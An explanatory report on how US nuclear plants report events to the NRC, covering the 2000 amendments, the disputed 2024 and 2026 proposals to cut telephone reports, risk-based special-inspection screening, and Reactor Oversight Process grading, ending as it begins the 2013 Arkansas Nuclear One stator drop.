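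The safety assessment must identify other equipment that could have done the failed equipment's job. For generator A, that was generator B, except during the six hours. This information may help a reader whose plant lacks the same backup see that the event could be serious there, even if its consequences were mild at the original site. If the reactor was shut down at the time, the licensee must also say whether the systems for the four safety functions were available. The rule does not require the licensee to calculate how close the plant came to core damage. Because the licensee is assessing its own event, it has an interest in finding that the consequences were small.

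The licensee then describes its planned corrective actions, including those meant to make similar events less likely. It must also mention any earlier similar events at the same plant that it knows of. Suppose a technician left a wire disconnected two years ago and the licensee responded with extra training. A second such event suggests that the training was not enough, and another plant might choose a test start instead of relying on training. The LER also gives the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions about the event.

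Sixty days may be too short to find the cause, and the rule requires the report to include the cause and failure mechanism only "if known." Commenters on the 2000 amendments expected that the longer deadline would give licensees time to finish their engineering evaluations and would reduce the number of revised reports. For an unusually complex or significant event, the NRC can issue a written demand for more information, which the licensee must supply as a supplement to the LER.

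### Who uses the reports

The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (NUREG-1022) lists how agency staff use plants' phone calls and written licensee event reports (LERs). They follow events as they unfold, check the assumptions behind plants' licenses, look for problems that may affect many plants, study trends and accident precursors, and share operating experience with the industry. A disconnected generator wire at one plant may look like an isolated fault, but if three other plants submit similar LERs, the NRC can send an information notice to every licensee with that type of generator.

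Plants use different names for the same equipment, which makes similar events harder to find. Each LER therefore labels the components and systems it mentions with codes from the Energy Industry Identification System, a 1983 standard. Idaho National Laboratory runs a public search page for LERs, so engineers at other plants and outsiders can look for similar events. The rule also still requires copies legible enough for "micrographic processing" (microfilm).

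NRC staff also use LERs to estimate how reliable safety equipment is. They calculate how often diesel generators fail to start by dividing failures by attempts, so two failures in 400 attempts gives an estimate of 0.5 percent. A false signal that starts a generator adds an unplanned attempt, and the generator may behave differently from one that technicians have prepared for a test. The staff compare unplanned starts with planned ones before deciding whether to combine the figures. In 2000 the NRC therefore kept the requirement to report false starts, although most commenters wanted it to rely on other sources, such as an industry equipment database. The agency answered that the database was voluntary and did not list false starts separately.

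The number of LERs is a poor measure of safety by itself, because it also depends on the reporting criteria. When the NRC replaced a general description of reportable safety systems with a fixed list in 2000, it expected fewer reports of actuations, even if the equipment started just as often. LERs also leave out many ordinary breakdowns. The licensee will often have nothing to report under 50.73 if one pump fails but its twin works and mechanics repair the failed pump within the allowed time.

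## Cutting back the reports: the 2000 amendments and the dispute since 2018

In July 1998, the NRC said in an advance notice, *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors*, that it was considering requiring fewer reports of events with little or no safety significance. It also wanted to fit the remaining requirements to its own needs and to risk. Staff held three public meetings that year and published a proposed rule in July 1999. According to an NRC staff paper, they then asked the Commission, the panel of up to five presidential appointees that heads the agency, to approve a final version. The NRC published the amendments in October 2000, and they took effect in January 2001.

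### What changed in 2000

Before the 2000 amendments, the telephone rule had only two deadlines for nonemergency events, one hour and four hours. The amendments added an eight-hour deadline and gave licensees more time to report most events.

| Event | Old deadline | Deadline after the 2000 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require | 1 hour | 4 hours |
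| Discharge of emergency core cooling water | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Major loss of emergency capability | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Serious degradation or an unanalyzed condition | 1 hour, or 4 if found during a shutdown | 8 hours |
| Actuation of a safety system other than by a scram | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Possible loss of a safety function | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Transport of a contaminated person | 4 hours | 8 hours |
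| Scram of a critical reactor | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| News release or notice to another agency | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| External threat, or an internal one such as a fire | 1 hour | Dropped |
| Large radioactive release | 4 hours | Dropped |

The NRC set reporting deadlines by how soon it might have to act. The deadline was four hours for events that the agency might want to follow while they were still going on, for instance by partly activating its response plan. It was eight hours if the NRC could take a day or so to decide what to do, such as whether to send a special inspection. Declared emergencies and emergency departures from the license kept the one-hour limit.

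The agency ended separate calls about threats and large releases because it expected emergency declarations to cover them. It also ended calls about most false signals and about plants found to be "outside the design basis." A plant's design basis is the set of functions and limits that its designers worked to. A plant can be outside it in ways that hardly matter, such as having a pipe support slightly weaker than a calculation assumed. Since 2000, a licensee has had to report such a condition under this criterion only if it significantly degrades safety.

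The 2000 amendments gave licensees more time to file written reports and exempted them from reporting late tests that the equipment then passed. Overall, the amendments delayed more reports than they abolished. Licensees still had to telephone the NRC within a working day about nearly everything on the old list that mattered for safety.

### The industry's petition and the Commission's conditions

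On August 2, 2018, Bill Pitesa of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to abolish all nonemergency telephone reports. Licensees would still have called about declared emergencies, but a scram or a failed cooling system would no longer have required a call by itself.

The industry's main argument was that the calls duplicate other sources of information. Resident inspectors work at the plant and soon learn of anything important, and the LER later gives a much fuller account than a call can. Unless someone has declared an emergency, the industry argued, the NRC rarely has anything urgent to do with the information. This is reasonable for many individual calls. In December 2025, for example, McGuire called the Operations Center about an event that the resident inspectors could have described just as well.

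The NRC staff recommended in November 2020 that the agency look at the criteria one by one. The Commission agreed in July 2021, and the NRC announced in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) that it would consider the petition in a rulemaking.

*Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024) sets out the conditions the Commission attached. The Commission told the staff not to pursue any change that made resident inspectors responsible for gathering, checking and passing on information that licensees now supply. It also told them to abandon the rulemaking if its costs outweighed its benefits, or if it would "unacceptably degrade" the NRC's situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of what is happening at the plants.

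The condition about residents was a problem for the industry's argument. Headquarters could learn from the residents what it used to learn from the licensee only if the residents passed it on, and the Commission had ruled out giving them that job. The condition about awareness was looser, since it allowed that some loss might be tolerable and set no limit on how much.

### Six of the eleven criteria

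In November 2022 the staff published a regulatory basis, a study of whether and how to change the rule. They recommended keeping five of the eleven criteria, deleting six, and revising the guidance on two. They also wanted to let licensees send some reports by means other than telephone. The staff received twelve sets of comments, none of which changed the recommendations. According to a set of NRC slides, the proposed rule was due to reach the Commission in May 2024 and the final rule in February 2026.

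Raymond Furstenau, then the NRC's acting executive director for operations, sent the Commission the draft rule on June 10, 2024, in paper SECY-24-0049. The table lists the six criteria the draft rule would have deleted. The last column gives the advice of a staff member who submitted an "alternate view" with the paper.

| Call that the 2024 draft would have ended | Does the same event require an LER? | Alternate view |
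|---|---|---|
| Discharge of emergency core cooling water | Yes | Keep, perhaps with more time |
| News release or notice to another agency | No | No objection recorded |
| Valid actuation of a listed safety system | Yes | Keep, perhaps with more time |
| Possible loss of a safety function | Yes | Keep, perhaps with more time |
| Transport of a contaminated person | No | No objection recorded |
| Major loss of emergency capability | No | Keep unchanged, or consult the states further |

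The remaining calls would have been about scrams, required shutdowns, emergency departures from the license, serious degradation and unanalyzed conditions. The last two are probably the ones that needed new guidance, because LaFlamme covered exactly those two in the September 2024 supplement.

Under the staff's test, any one of three grounds was enough to delete a criterion: the events it covered were not important to safety, they did not require prompt NRC action, or the agency could track them in another way. The possible loss of a safety function is hard to call unimportant, so the case for deleting that criterion must rest mainly on the other two grounds. In 2000 the NRC had given the same criterion an eight-hour deadline because it thought it might want to act within about a day.

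For the calls that remained, Furstenau proposed letting licensees file some nonemergency reports online instead, through an NRC portal called MAP-X. The portal would have passed the reports to the duty officer at headquarters and to the staff who study operating experience. Nobody seems to have objected much to this part.

### Would the NRC still know enough?

Currently, after a call, the Operations Center emails the report to the people concerned and adds it to the database and the public website. Furstenau acknowledges that if the six criteria were removed, headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. Those events would not appear in the database or on the website, and technical staff at headquarters would learn of them only through other routine channels. The paper still concludes that routine inspections and LERs would keep the agency sufficiently aware of events, in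 proportion to their significance.

This works better for some of the six kinds of event than for others. If emergency cooling water enters the reactor, the licensee must still send the NRC an LER within 60 days, and the reactor will often have scrammed as well, which requires a call anyway. But three of the six need no LER, so unless the licensee had some other reason to report them, the staff were relying on the inspectors alone.

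The Fermi 2 report about a stuck valve, which the licensee retracted after 48 days, came later but is a useful case. Under the 2024 draft, the licensee would not have had to call about a lost safety function or, after its analysis, submit an LER. The public would probably never have seen an entry about the valve. For those 48 days nobody knew that the injection system would have worked, and NRC engineers at headquarters could follow the question only because of the call, which must look to the industry like a waste of everyone's time.

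One staff member formally objected to the paper through the NRC's nonconcurrence process, partly on grounds of openness, which the agency lists among its Principles of Good Regulation. The duplication argument is weakest on this point, because a resident inspector's knowledge doesn't help someone living near the plant who reads the daily event list. Furstenau describes the new process as one that "maintains openness," but that is hard to reconcile with the admission that some events would no longer appear on the public list.

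The same staff member argued that the draft broke the Commission's conditions because residents would end up doing the reporting, and because the staff had not shown that it could make up for the lost awareness without relying on them. The paper responds that the rule would not require residents to gather, verify or communicate anything beyond what existing procedures call for. That may be true of their formal duties, but in practice a manager at headquarters who hears a rumor about a plant will presumably phone the resident. The response also depends on the amount of routine inspection, which the NRC has since cut.

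The last recorded ground was that the draft did not fully consider new reactor designs. The paper calls its approach "technology-inclusive," but the term refers to how reports are sent, such as through the web portal, not to which events a molten-salt or sodium-cooled plant should report to the NRC. The agency later wrote a separate list of reportable events for plants licensed under Part 53.

The alternate view suggested a compromise: if the trouble was that licensees had to interrupt their work to meet an eight-hour deadline, the NRC could lengthen the deadline and still get the information. The staff considered longer deadlines as one of their options, and rejected the alternate view in a written response. They also considered replacing the calls with a written-report requirement, which might have covered some of the events that now need no LER.

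### The states and the size of the savings

States have the most at stake in the criterion on emergency capability. If the sirens around a plant fail, or the plant loses its telephone link to the county, the officials who would order an evacuation need to know. The alternate view was that the NRC should either keep this criterion or ask the states how its loss might hamper their response. If the NRC deleted the requirement, licensees could still call the state, and some state and local governments require such notices themselves, but those governments would have to maintain the arrangements without a federal rule behind them.

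The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* counts this as a cost. It estimates that the 2024 draft would have cost state and local governments about $250,000 over the life of the rule, while saving the NRC about $2.2 million and the industry about $1.7 million. The net benefit is about $3.7 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year, and $4.7 million at 3 percent. At 7 percent, the staff's simulation gave a 90 percent range of $1.6 million to $6.1 million. The largest source of uncertainty was the future number of calls.

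These are small sums. The industry's gain works out to roughly $18,000 for each of the 94 reactors then running, over the life of the rule. Money alone can hardly explain why the industry has wanted the change for so long. It may care more about sparing control room staff a distraction.

The estimate also does little to settle who was right about awareness, because the summary of costs and benefits has no entry for what the NRC or the public would lose by hearing about an event later, or not at all. With that loss left out, deleting almost any report will show a net benefit, since every report takes someone's time. Yet if one early call in twenty years let the NRC prevent a serious accident, the savings would be trivial by comparison. The calculation rests on the staff's judgment that the draft would not affect the agency's ability to protect the public.

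The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts that advises the Commission, chose not to review the draft rule, so no outside technical body checked the judgment at this stage.

### Executive Order 14300 and the September 2026 proposal

On May 23, 2025, before the NRC had finished this rulemaking, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission." It directed the agency to review and overhaul its rules within 18 months, according to Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026). That put the deadline at November 23, 2026.

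The dispute over telephone reports became a small part of a very large project. A September 18 letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), counts 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. The letter supports efficient regulation but questions whether the NRC has adequately evaluated the combined effect of so many changes on safety, particularly radiation protection. It also asks the agency for staff nonconcurrences, the kind of document that records the objections to the 2024 draft.

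On September 11, 2026, the NRC announced a proposed rule called "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight." According to gHale, the rule would "update requirements for reporting nonemergency events." It also covers earthquake design, control-room staffing, applicants' financial qualifications and the trust funds that pay for dismantling old plants.

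The NRC published the proposal on September 24 and took comments until November 9, according to its *Documents for Comment*. That gave the public 46 days to comment on the whole package. In 2024 the staff had planned 60 days for comments on the telephone reports alone.

The proposal continues the earlier effort, since the NRC lists it under the dockets of both the 2018 petition and the 2024 draft. But in its announcement the NRC does not say which telephone criteria would change, or whether the written-report rule would also change. On the same day, the NRC issued a draft fourth revision of NUREG-1022, its reporting manual, for comment. The manual has long covered both rules, so a new edition doesn't show that both will change. The agency seems to expect to keep receiving LERs, because that month it also asked for comments on the information it collects through the LER form.

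The NRC's actions earlier in 2026 are better clues to what the September proposal contains. The February enforcement memorandum and Part 53 both dispense with the same five telephone criteria, all among the six in the 2024 draft. The alternate view was to keep the sixth, on major losses of emergency capability, unchanged. The agency may therefore have accepted that view on this point, though neither document settles what is in the proposal.

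The NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. In February, its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) still scheduled the proposal for May 7 and the final rule for November 23, the president's 18-month deadline. By September, the final rule had slipped to March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline.

Because of the delay, unless the NRC has extended the February memorandum beyond November 23, inspectors can again cite licensees for failing to make calls that the agency has treated as unnecessary for most of the year.

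## How the NRC decides whether an event needs a special inspection

The operations officer who takes a licensee's call records it and alerts the duty officer for the plant's NRC region. The region must then judge whether the inspectors already at the plant can follow up on the event alone. If they can't, the NRC may set up a reactive inspection (one that responds to a particular event), though most calls don't lead to one. The three levels of reactive inspection, from least to most formal, are a special inspection, an augmented inspection team and an incident investigation team.

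The NRC (2023) set out its policy in Management Directive 8.3, revised in May 2023. Inspection Manual Chapter 0309, NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), gives the detailed instructions for reactors. The NRC reissued the chapter on May 28, 2025, according to its list of current inspection documents (NRC, 2026). The basic method survived, since NRC's *Follow-up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025), an inspection procedure from that September, still describes the same two tests and kinds of team. The directive, which governs the chapter, also contains the risk thresholds. The recent cuts to routine inspection were not aimed at the decision on special inspections. In a paper on revising the Reactor Oversight Process, NRC staff wrote that their proposals concerned only baseline inspections and the criteria for documenting findings.

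### The first hours

Inspectors at the plant make the first assessment. They find out what state the reactor is in, which equipment failed, what was already out for maintenance and whether the operators made mistakes. They also check whether equipment that wasn't needed during the event was available, because the danger was greater if it wasn't. They confirm that the licensee chose the right emergency class and notified the NRC and the state on time. They have to stay out of the operators' way, so they may have to read the control panels and save their questions for later. If no inspector is available, the operations officer at headquarters fills in until someone from the region can respond.

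This work can start with a telephone report, but inspectors can also act on a problem they notice themselves. They also review every LER, normally within a year of its arrival, and can look into why a licensee retracted a call. At Fermi 2, for example, an inspector could have examined the calculation that is missing from the public record.

According to the NRC's *Change Notice 25-029* (2025), the September 2025 revision of the follow-up procedure cut inspection hours and clarified that inspectors need not inspect an event again just to close its licensee event report (LER). The procedure now budgets 45 hours for a site with one reactor and 55 for most sites with two, although complicated events can take more.

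### The yes-or-no criteria

Regional staff first compare the event with a list of criteria. They answer yes or no to whether it

- went beyond the plant's design basis,
- involved a major deficiency in design, construction or operation that other plants might share,
- caused a significant loss of integrity in the fuel, the reactor coolant boundary or the containment,
- caused the loss of a safety function, or several failures in systems that were responding to an actual event,
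- might have other adverse implications for plants elsewhere,
- involved a significant and unexpected interaction between systems,
- involved repeated failures of safety equipment or repeated operating problems, or
- raised questions about how well the licensee runs the plant.

If an event meets any criterion on the list, the NRC estimates its risk. The list is meant to save analysts from doing a detailed estimate for events that are well understood and not very dangerous. On its own it screens out few events, because an inspector who is uneasy about the operators can nearly always answer yes to the last criterion.

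The 2023 edition of the chapter also lists ten kinds of event that normally need no evaluation unless something made them worse. They include a scram without complications, an instrument found out of calibration in a routine test, and an isolated test failure. Judging by the licensee's report, the December 2025 scram at McGuire was probably one of these. The stuck valve at Fermi 2 is harder to classify because it was found in a routine test but at first seemed to threaten a safety function.

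Other criteria can lead to an inspection team without any risk estimate. NRC managers consider an incident investigation team if the event led to a site area emergency, exceeded a safety limit in the technical specifications, or involved an intruder in the plant's protected area. They also consider one if the circumstances are unusually complex or if nobody understands them well enough. They consider an augmented inspection team after confirmed tampering with important safety equipment. They consider a special inspection if the licensee seriously mishandled its emergency plan during an actual event, such as by failing to notify the authorities, or if someone has stolen a guard's weapon.

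Under the 2023 edition, an event can also warrant a special inspection if the NRC expects it to cause significant, heightened public or government concern, but only if the licensee has reported it under 50.72. If the NRC abolishes some of the telephone reports, the events they covered could no longer meet this criterion as worded.

### The probability of core damage

The second test is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the estimated probability that the reactor core would have been damaged, given that the event happened as it did. Analysts treat equipment that failed or was out for maintenance as unavailable. For equipment that worked or was not needed, they use its usual probability of failure, because they want to know how much protection was left. The NRC has a computer model of each plant to calculate this, and its analysts may have a first estimate within four to eight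 hours of receiving the relevant information.

Suppose a storm cuts off the grid at a plant with two emergency diesel generators, one of which is out of service for maintenance. The core will be damaged only if the other generator fails (probability 0.05), the grid stays down too long (0.1), and the last backup fails (0.01). Multiplying these gives a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. If both generators are out when the storm hits, only the last two conditions remain, so the CCDP is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

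| Estimated CCDP | The same as odds | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.000001 | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | No additional inspection |
| 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Special inspection |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Special inspection or augmented inspection team |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Augmented inspection team or incident investigation team |
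| Above 0.001 | More than 1 in 1,000 | Incident investigation team |

With one generator left, the plant falls in the band where the NRC chooses between a special inspection and an augmented inspection team. With neither generator left, it is at the top of the next band, and any higher estimate would point to an incident investigation team alone.

The overlaps let managers consider how uncertain the estimate is and how the event measured up against the yes-or-no criteria. If the remaining generator started late and nobody knew why, the region might well prefer the augmented team. If it started normally and ran until grid power returned, a special inspection would probably be enough.

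A damaged core is far more dangerous to the public if radioactive material can escape the containment before people have left the area. For events that affect the containment, analysts therefore also estimate the probability of a large early release, if they can. The thresholds for that probability are ten times lower than those for core damage.

### Who decides

The regional administrator, who heads the regional office, can launch a special inspection without consulting headquarters. But if the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is 0.00001 or higher, the region must promptly involve headquarters. Analysts there also assess the risk and try to agree with the region on a figure. If they can't agree, they should explain any difference that could affect the decision. The regional administrator still chooses between a special inspection and an augmented inspection team, but must first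 consult the directors of the offices for reactor regulation and for security and incident response.

If an incident investigation team is a possibility, those two directors consult the regional administrator and make a recommendation. The executive director for operations, the head of the NRC staff, then decides. In the storm example, the regional administrator would decide what to do about the plant with one generator, and the executive director would decide what to do about the plant with none.

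The table gives recommendations, so the region does not have to inspect when the CCDP falls inside the special inspection band. If the region screens an event and decides against an inspection, it must write down its reasons.

### When nothing has happened yet

The NRC applies the same bands to a degraded condition, such as a generator that was broken but not needed at the time. Analysts estimate how much the condition raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. For the hypothetical plant whose generator A could not start for 20 days, they would have to include the probability of losing the grid during those 20 days.

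If that plant loses the grid about three times in a century, the probability of a loss within any 20 days is roughly 0.0016. Multiplying this by the 0.00005 from the storm example gives about 0.00000008. The six hours when generator B was also out add about 0.00000002, for a total of 0.0000001. This is a tenth of the lowest threshold, so the NRC would probably not send a team based on this number.

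If a storm had cut off the grid during those six hours, the CCDP would have been 0.001, ten thousand times higher, even though the licensee's mistake would have been the same. A low estimate for a degraded condition may therefore partly reflect luck, which is one reason to keep criteria such as repeated failures alongside the estimate.

### What the teams do

Special inspections and augmented inspection teams have much the same aims and organization, but the NRC uses augmented teams for more serious events. The NRC procedures for both date from June 2022. Under each, the leader supervises the inspection and reviews the charter, which sets the inspection's scope. An incident investigation team works quite differently.

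| | Special inspection or augmented inspection team | Incident investigation team |
|---|---|---|
| Size and members | One or more technical experts, mainly from the region, with help from elsewhere if needed | Technical experts led by a senior NRC manager, with the number depending on the event |
| Earlier work on the plant | Allowed | No significant involvement, as far as possible |
| Reports to | Regional administrator, in most reactor cases | Executive director for operations |
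| Start | As soon as practicable once the plant is safe and stable | The same, and after any NRC emergency response has ended |
| Final report | An inspection report, with no deadline in the directive | Within 45 days of the team's activation, unless the executive director allows more |

A charter typically tells the team to establish the sequence of events, how the equipment and operators performed, whether there were earlier warning signs, and what the licensee has done to make the plant safe for now. Managers can change the charter if the team finds something new. The charter should not include the licensee's long-term corrective actions, because reviewing them could delay sharing the facts with other plants. Other inspectors review those actions later.

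An incident investigation team must also consider whether the NRC's own actions before and during the event were timely and adequate, so its members should be new to the plant. An inspector who had missed a warning sign would have a reason to play it down. The executive director normally has the team brief the Commission about a week after it delivers its report. The NRC publishes the report, and the licensee and agency staff comment on it. The executive director then assigns follow-up work, which the Commission must approve.

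Meanwhile, the regional administrator can act to preserve evidence by sending the licensee a confirmatory action letter. The letter records commitments such as leaving failed equipment untouched, preserving data and, where appropriate, not restarting without the NRC's agreement. If the event led to an incident investigation and a shutdown, NRC managers review the licensee's decision to restart, and the executive director must concur. A plant can therefore stay shut down for weeks without any change to its license.

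### Facts first, findings afterwards

The directive excludes violations from an incident investigation team's work, and the team does not decide whether the plant may restart. For the other two kinds of team, the NRC handles enforcement through its normal offices and procedures. During the inspection or shortly after it, inspectors evaluate the licensee's performance. The agency then grades any findings separately, as it did after an augmented inspection team went to Arkansas Nuclear One in 2013. Inspectors refer suspected deliberate wrongdoing to the NRC's allegation process, whether or not the agency sends a team.

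NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual chapter on grading findings, adds that the agency did not design the early risk estimate for that purpose. The CCDP measures how much protection the plant lost, regardless of whose fault it was. The licensee in the storm example did not cause the storm, and the technical specifications may well have allowed it to take one generator apart, so the event could justify an augmented inspection team and still produce no finding. Separating the risk estimate from fault should also make it easier for plant staff to talk to the team, although they know that the NRC can later use what they say.

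### Where the screening can fail

An early estimate can easily be wrong by enough to change the response. Suppose the analysts learn that the remaining generator has had trouble starting in recent tests, and raise its failure probability from 0.05 to 0.2. The CCDP rises to 0.0002, an incident investigation team becomes an option, and the decision moves from the region to the executive director. If they instead find that the last backup is ten times as reliable as they thought, the CCDP falls to 0.000005 and the recommended response is only a special inspection.

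Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the failures are independent. If the ice that brought down the power lines also blocked the generator's air intake, 0.05 is much too low. The directive therefore has the staff consider which chain of failures contributes most to the risk, how confident they are in the numbers for it, and how much the uncertain numbers affect the result.

The risk model leaves out some events, and it may not be useful for assessing tampering, a worker's radiation dose or a crew that ignored its procedures. The NRC relies on the yes-or-no criteria for these events, and it tells staff to do the same when they can't sensibly quantify the risk. But applying words such as "significant" and "complex" takes a lot of judgment, and two regions could reasonably reach different answers about the same event.

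The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2023) examined this problem and recommended a well-defined screening process with examples, and periodic checks on how well the directive and the chapter were working. It also called for complete screening forms and the publication of decisions that contain nothing sensitive. In response, the NRC replaced the October 2011 version of Chapter 0309. The additions listed in NRC's *Change Notice 23-036* (2023) include a seven-day limit for completing evaluations, examples, and the publication of non-sensitive decisions. In November 2024 the NRC also set up a review of the directive every five years.

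Outsiders can now often read why the NRC decided not to send a team, though they may have to wait until it publishes a related inspection report. They usually find nothing about an event that the NRC regional office considered too minor to evaluate.

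## How inspection findings are graded and what each grade triggers

After an inspection, the NRC uses its Reactor Oversight Process to grade what the licensee did wrong and decide how closely to watch the plant. It introduced the process in April 2000 because the previous system had a reputation for being subjective and inconsistent. The process divides safety into seven areas called cornerstones. Three concern the reactor: preventing events that could start an accident, keeping the systems that respond to them ready, and keeping the barriers around the radioactive material intact. The others are emergency preparedness, radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and security.

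Inspectors make findings, and licensees report statistics called performance indicators. Each finding or indicator gets a color, from green through white and yellow to red. The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to set a plant's level of oversight based on its colors.

### What counts as a finding

A finding starts with a performance deficiency, meaning that the licensee failed to meet a requirement or a standard it had set for itself, and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. Unlike a storm that cuts off the grid, a wire left disconnected on a diesel generator is a performance deficiency, because a test start after the work would have revealed the mistake.

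The deficiency becomes a finding only if the NRC also judges it "more than minor." Inspectors used to decide this with general questions, such as whether the problem could become more serious if nobody corrected it. In 2013, the number of green findings differed so much between NRC regions that the agency later gave inspectors extra guidance and training. The issue was still coming up in surveys and evaluations in 2023.

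In March 2026 the Commission approved a stricter test, under which a deficiency is more than minor only if it has had some actual effect. A mistake that causes a scram meets the test, but one that only makes a future scram more likely does not. A design error in safety equipment meets it if the error leaves a pump unable to do its job, but not if it only reduces the pump's margin. The licensee must still correct a minor violation, although the NRC will not normally describe it in a public inspection report.

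### What the colors mean

For most reactor equipment, a finding's color depends on how much the deficiency raised the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that the core will be damaged. If the deficiency affected the containment, analysts also estimate the increase in the frequency of a large early release. The NRC sets lower thresholds for this increase than for the increase in core damage frequency.

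| Color | Safety significance | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.0000001 |
| White | Low | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| Yellow | Moderate | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| Red | High | Above 0.0001 | Above 0.00001 |

Suppose a badly installed valve raises a plant's core damage frequency by 0.00002 per year, and mechanics find and fix it after three months. Analysts multiply the increase by the fraction of a year it lasted, which they can work out from the dates in the LER. The result is 0.00002 × 0.25 = 0.000005, so the finding is white. If the valve had stayed in place for more than six months, the result would have passed 0.00001 and the finding would have been yellow.

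The hypothetical plant whose generator could not start for 20 days would get a green finding, since the added risk was only about 0.0000001.

Risk models are of little use for grading a poor emergency drill or a lapse by security guards, so the NRC has separate methods for the emergency preparedness and security cornerstones. It also has a method based on qualitative criteria.

If a finding may be more serious than green, a panel of NRC managers reviews it and the agency sends the licensee a preliminary color. The licensee can present its own analysis at a regulatory conference before the NRC settles the final color. The licensee can also appeal the final color, but the finding counts against the plant during the appeal.

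### Indicators that use reported events

Licensees calculate their own performance indicators and send them to the NRC about 21 days after each quarter ends. Several indicators count events that the licensee may also have to report by telephone or in writing. The table gives their long-standing thresholds.

| Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours with the reactor critical | More than 3 | More than 6 | More than 25 |
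| Unplanned scrams with complications, over four quarters | More than 1 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Unplanned power changes of more than 20 percent, per 7,000 critical hours | More than 6 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Safety-system functional failures, over four quarters | More than 5 for pressurized-water reactors, more than 6 for boiling-water reactors | No threshold | No threshold |

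The indicator is the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours, which is about how long a reactor is critical if it runs for 80 percent of the year. If a plant has four unplanned scrams in 8,000 critical hours, its indicator is 4 × 7,000 / 8,000 = 3.5, which is white. With three, it would be 2.6, which is green.

The indicator for safety-system functional failures counts events that licensees report in LERs as conditions that could have prevented a safety function. When Fermi 2 retracted its report of a stuck valve, it also avoided adding a failure to this count. The incentive to retract is weak, though, because the indicator stays green even if a boiling-water reactor such as Fermi 2 has six failures in a year.

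The threshold for functional failures may be too high to matter. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff wrote that every indicator above green from 2015 to 2024 involved plant transients (upsets such as scrams). If so, no plant crossed the functional-failure threshold in those ten years.

If a white indicator returns to green before the NRC has completed its follow-up inspection, the agency opens a white finding to replace it, so a licensee can't avoid follow-up by waiting for old scrams to drop out of the count. When an inspection finding and an indicator have the same underlying cause, the NRC generally counts the problem only once.

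### The Action Matrix, column by column

The current matrix is in NRC's manual chapter *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (May 2026). An input is a colored finding or indicator that counts in deciding which column a plant falls in.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Inspection | Meetings and demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only green inputs, or white findings that the licensee identified itself | Baseline inspections | None beyond the routine |
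| 2. Regulatory response | One or more other white inputs | Baseline, plus a review of how the licensee explained and fixed the problem | A regional manager discusses the problem with the licensee |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow input | Baseline, plus a broader review in which the NRC checks for itself how far the problem extends | Normally a public meeting with the regional administrator |
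| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more yellow inputs, or one red | Baseline, plus the broadest review, including the plant's safety culture | Public meeting with the executive director for operations or a delegate, a meeting with the Commission, and a confirmatory action letter |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public | A separate program for plants that are shut down | Shutdown order, then meetings with the executive director or a delegate and with the Commission |

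The extra inspections in Columns 2 to 4 mainly test whether the licensee found the right cause. If a valve failed because a mechanic used the wrong bolt, the licensee has to replace the bolt and also find out why the wrong one was available and whether mechanics used it elsewhere. The plant stays in its column until it passes the inspection.

A finding counts from the start of the quarter in which inspectors presented it to the licensee, even if the NRC takes months to decide its color. A licensee can therefore learn in June that its plant has been in Column 4 since January.

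The NRC expects a licensee in Column 4 to have outsiders assess its safety culture and to meet with the Commission within about six months. The NRC must issue a confirmatory action letter listing the improvements that would let the plant leave the column. It must also consider, but does not have to issue, a formal demand for information or an order, which can go as far as shutting down the plant.

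A plant moves to Column 5 only when NRC officials conclude that they can no longer rely on the licensee, perhaps because it has committed several serious violations or repeatedly failed to fix known problems. No combination of colors is enough on its own. Officials normally expect the plant to have gone through Column 4 first, but the manual doesn't require this.

Most plants are far from facing such measures. For 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in Column 1 and the other five were in Column 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

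The Commission made the matrix more lenient in January 2026, in the first of that year's two NRC memoranda titled *Staff Requirements*. Previously, enough white inputs could together put a plant in Column 3. Now white inputs alone leave it in Column 2, however many there are. Under the new rule, each white finding counts as a small problem, which it usually is, but five at one plant may also be evidence of bad management.

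The same memorandum stopped counting white findings that licensees identify themselves, so these findings no longer move a licensee into a worse column. Morgan Lewis describes this as an incentive for licensees to look for their own problems. The NRC still checks the repair.

### The dropped stator at Arkansas Nuclear One

Entergy operates two reactors at Arkansas Nuclear One. In March 2013, Unit 1 was shut down for refueling, and workers were replacing the stator, the stationary part of its generator. Entergy's *Arkansas Nuclear One Plans for Unit 2 Restart* (2013) gives the stator's weight as 550 tons. At about 7:45 a.m. on March 31, the lifting rig collapsed and the stator fell, killing one worker and injuring eight. Unit 1 lost its off-site power, and Unit 2 shut down automatically.

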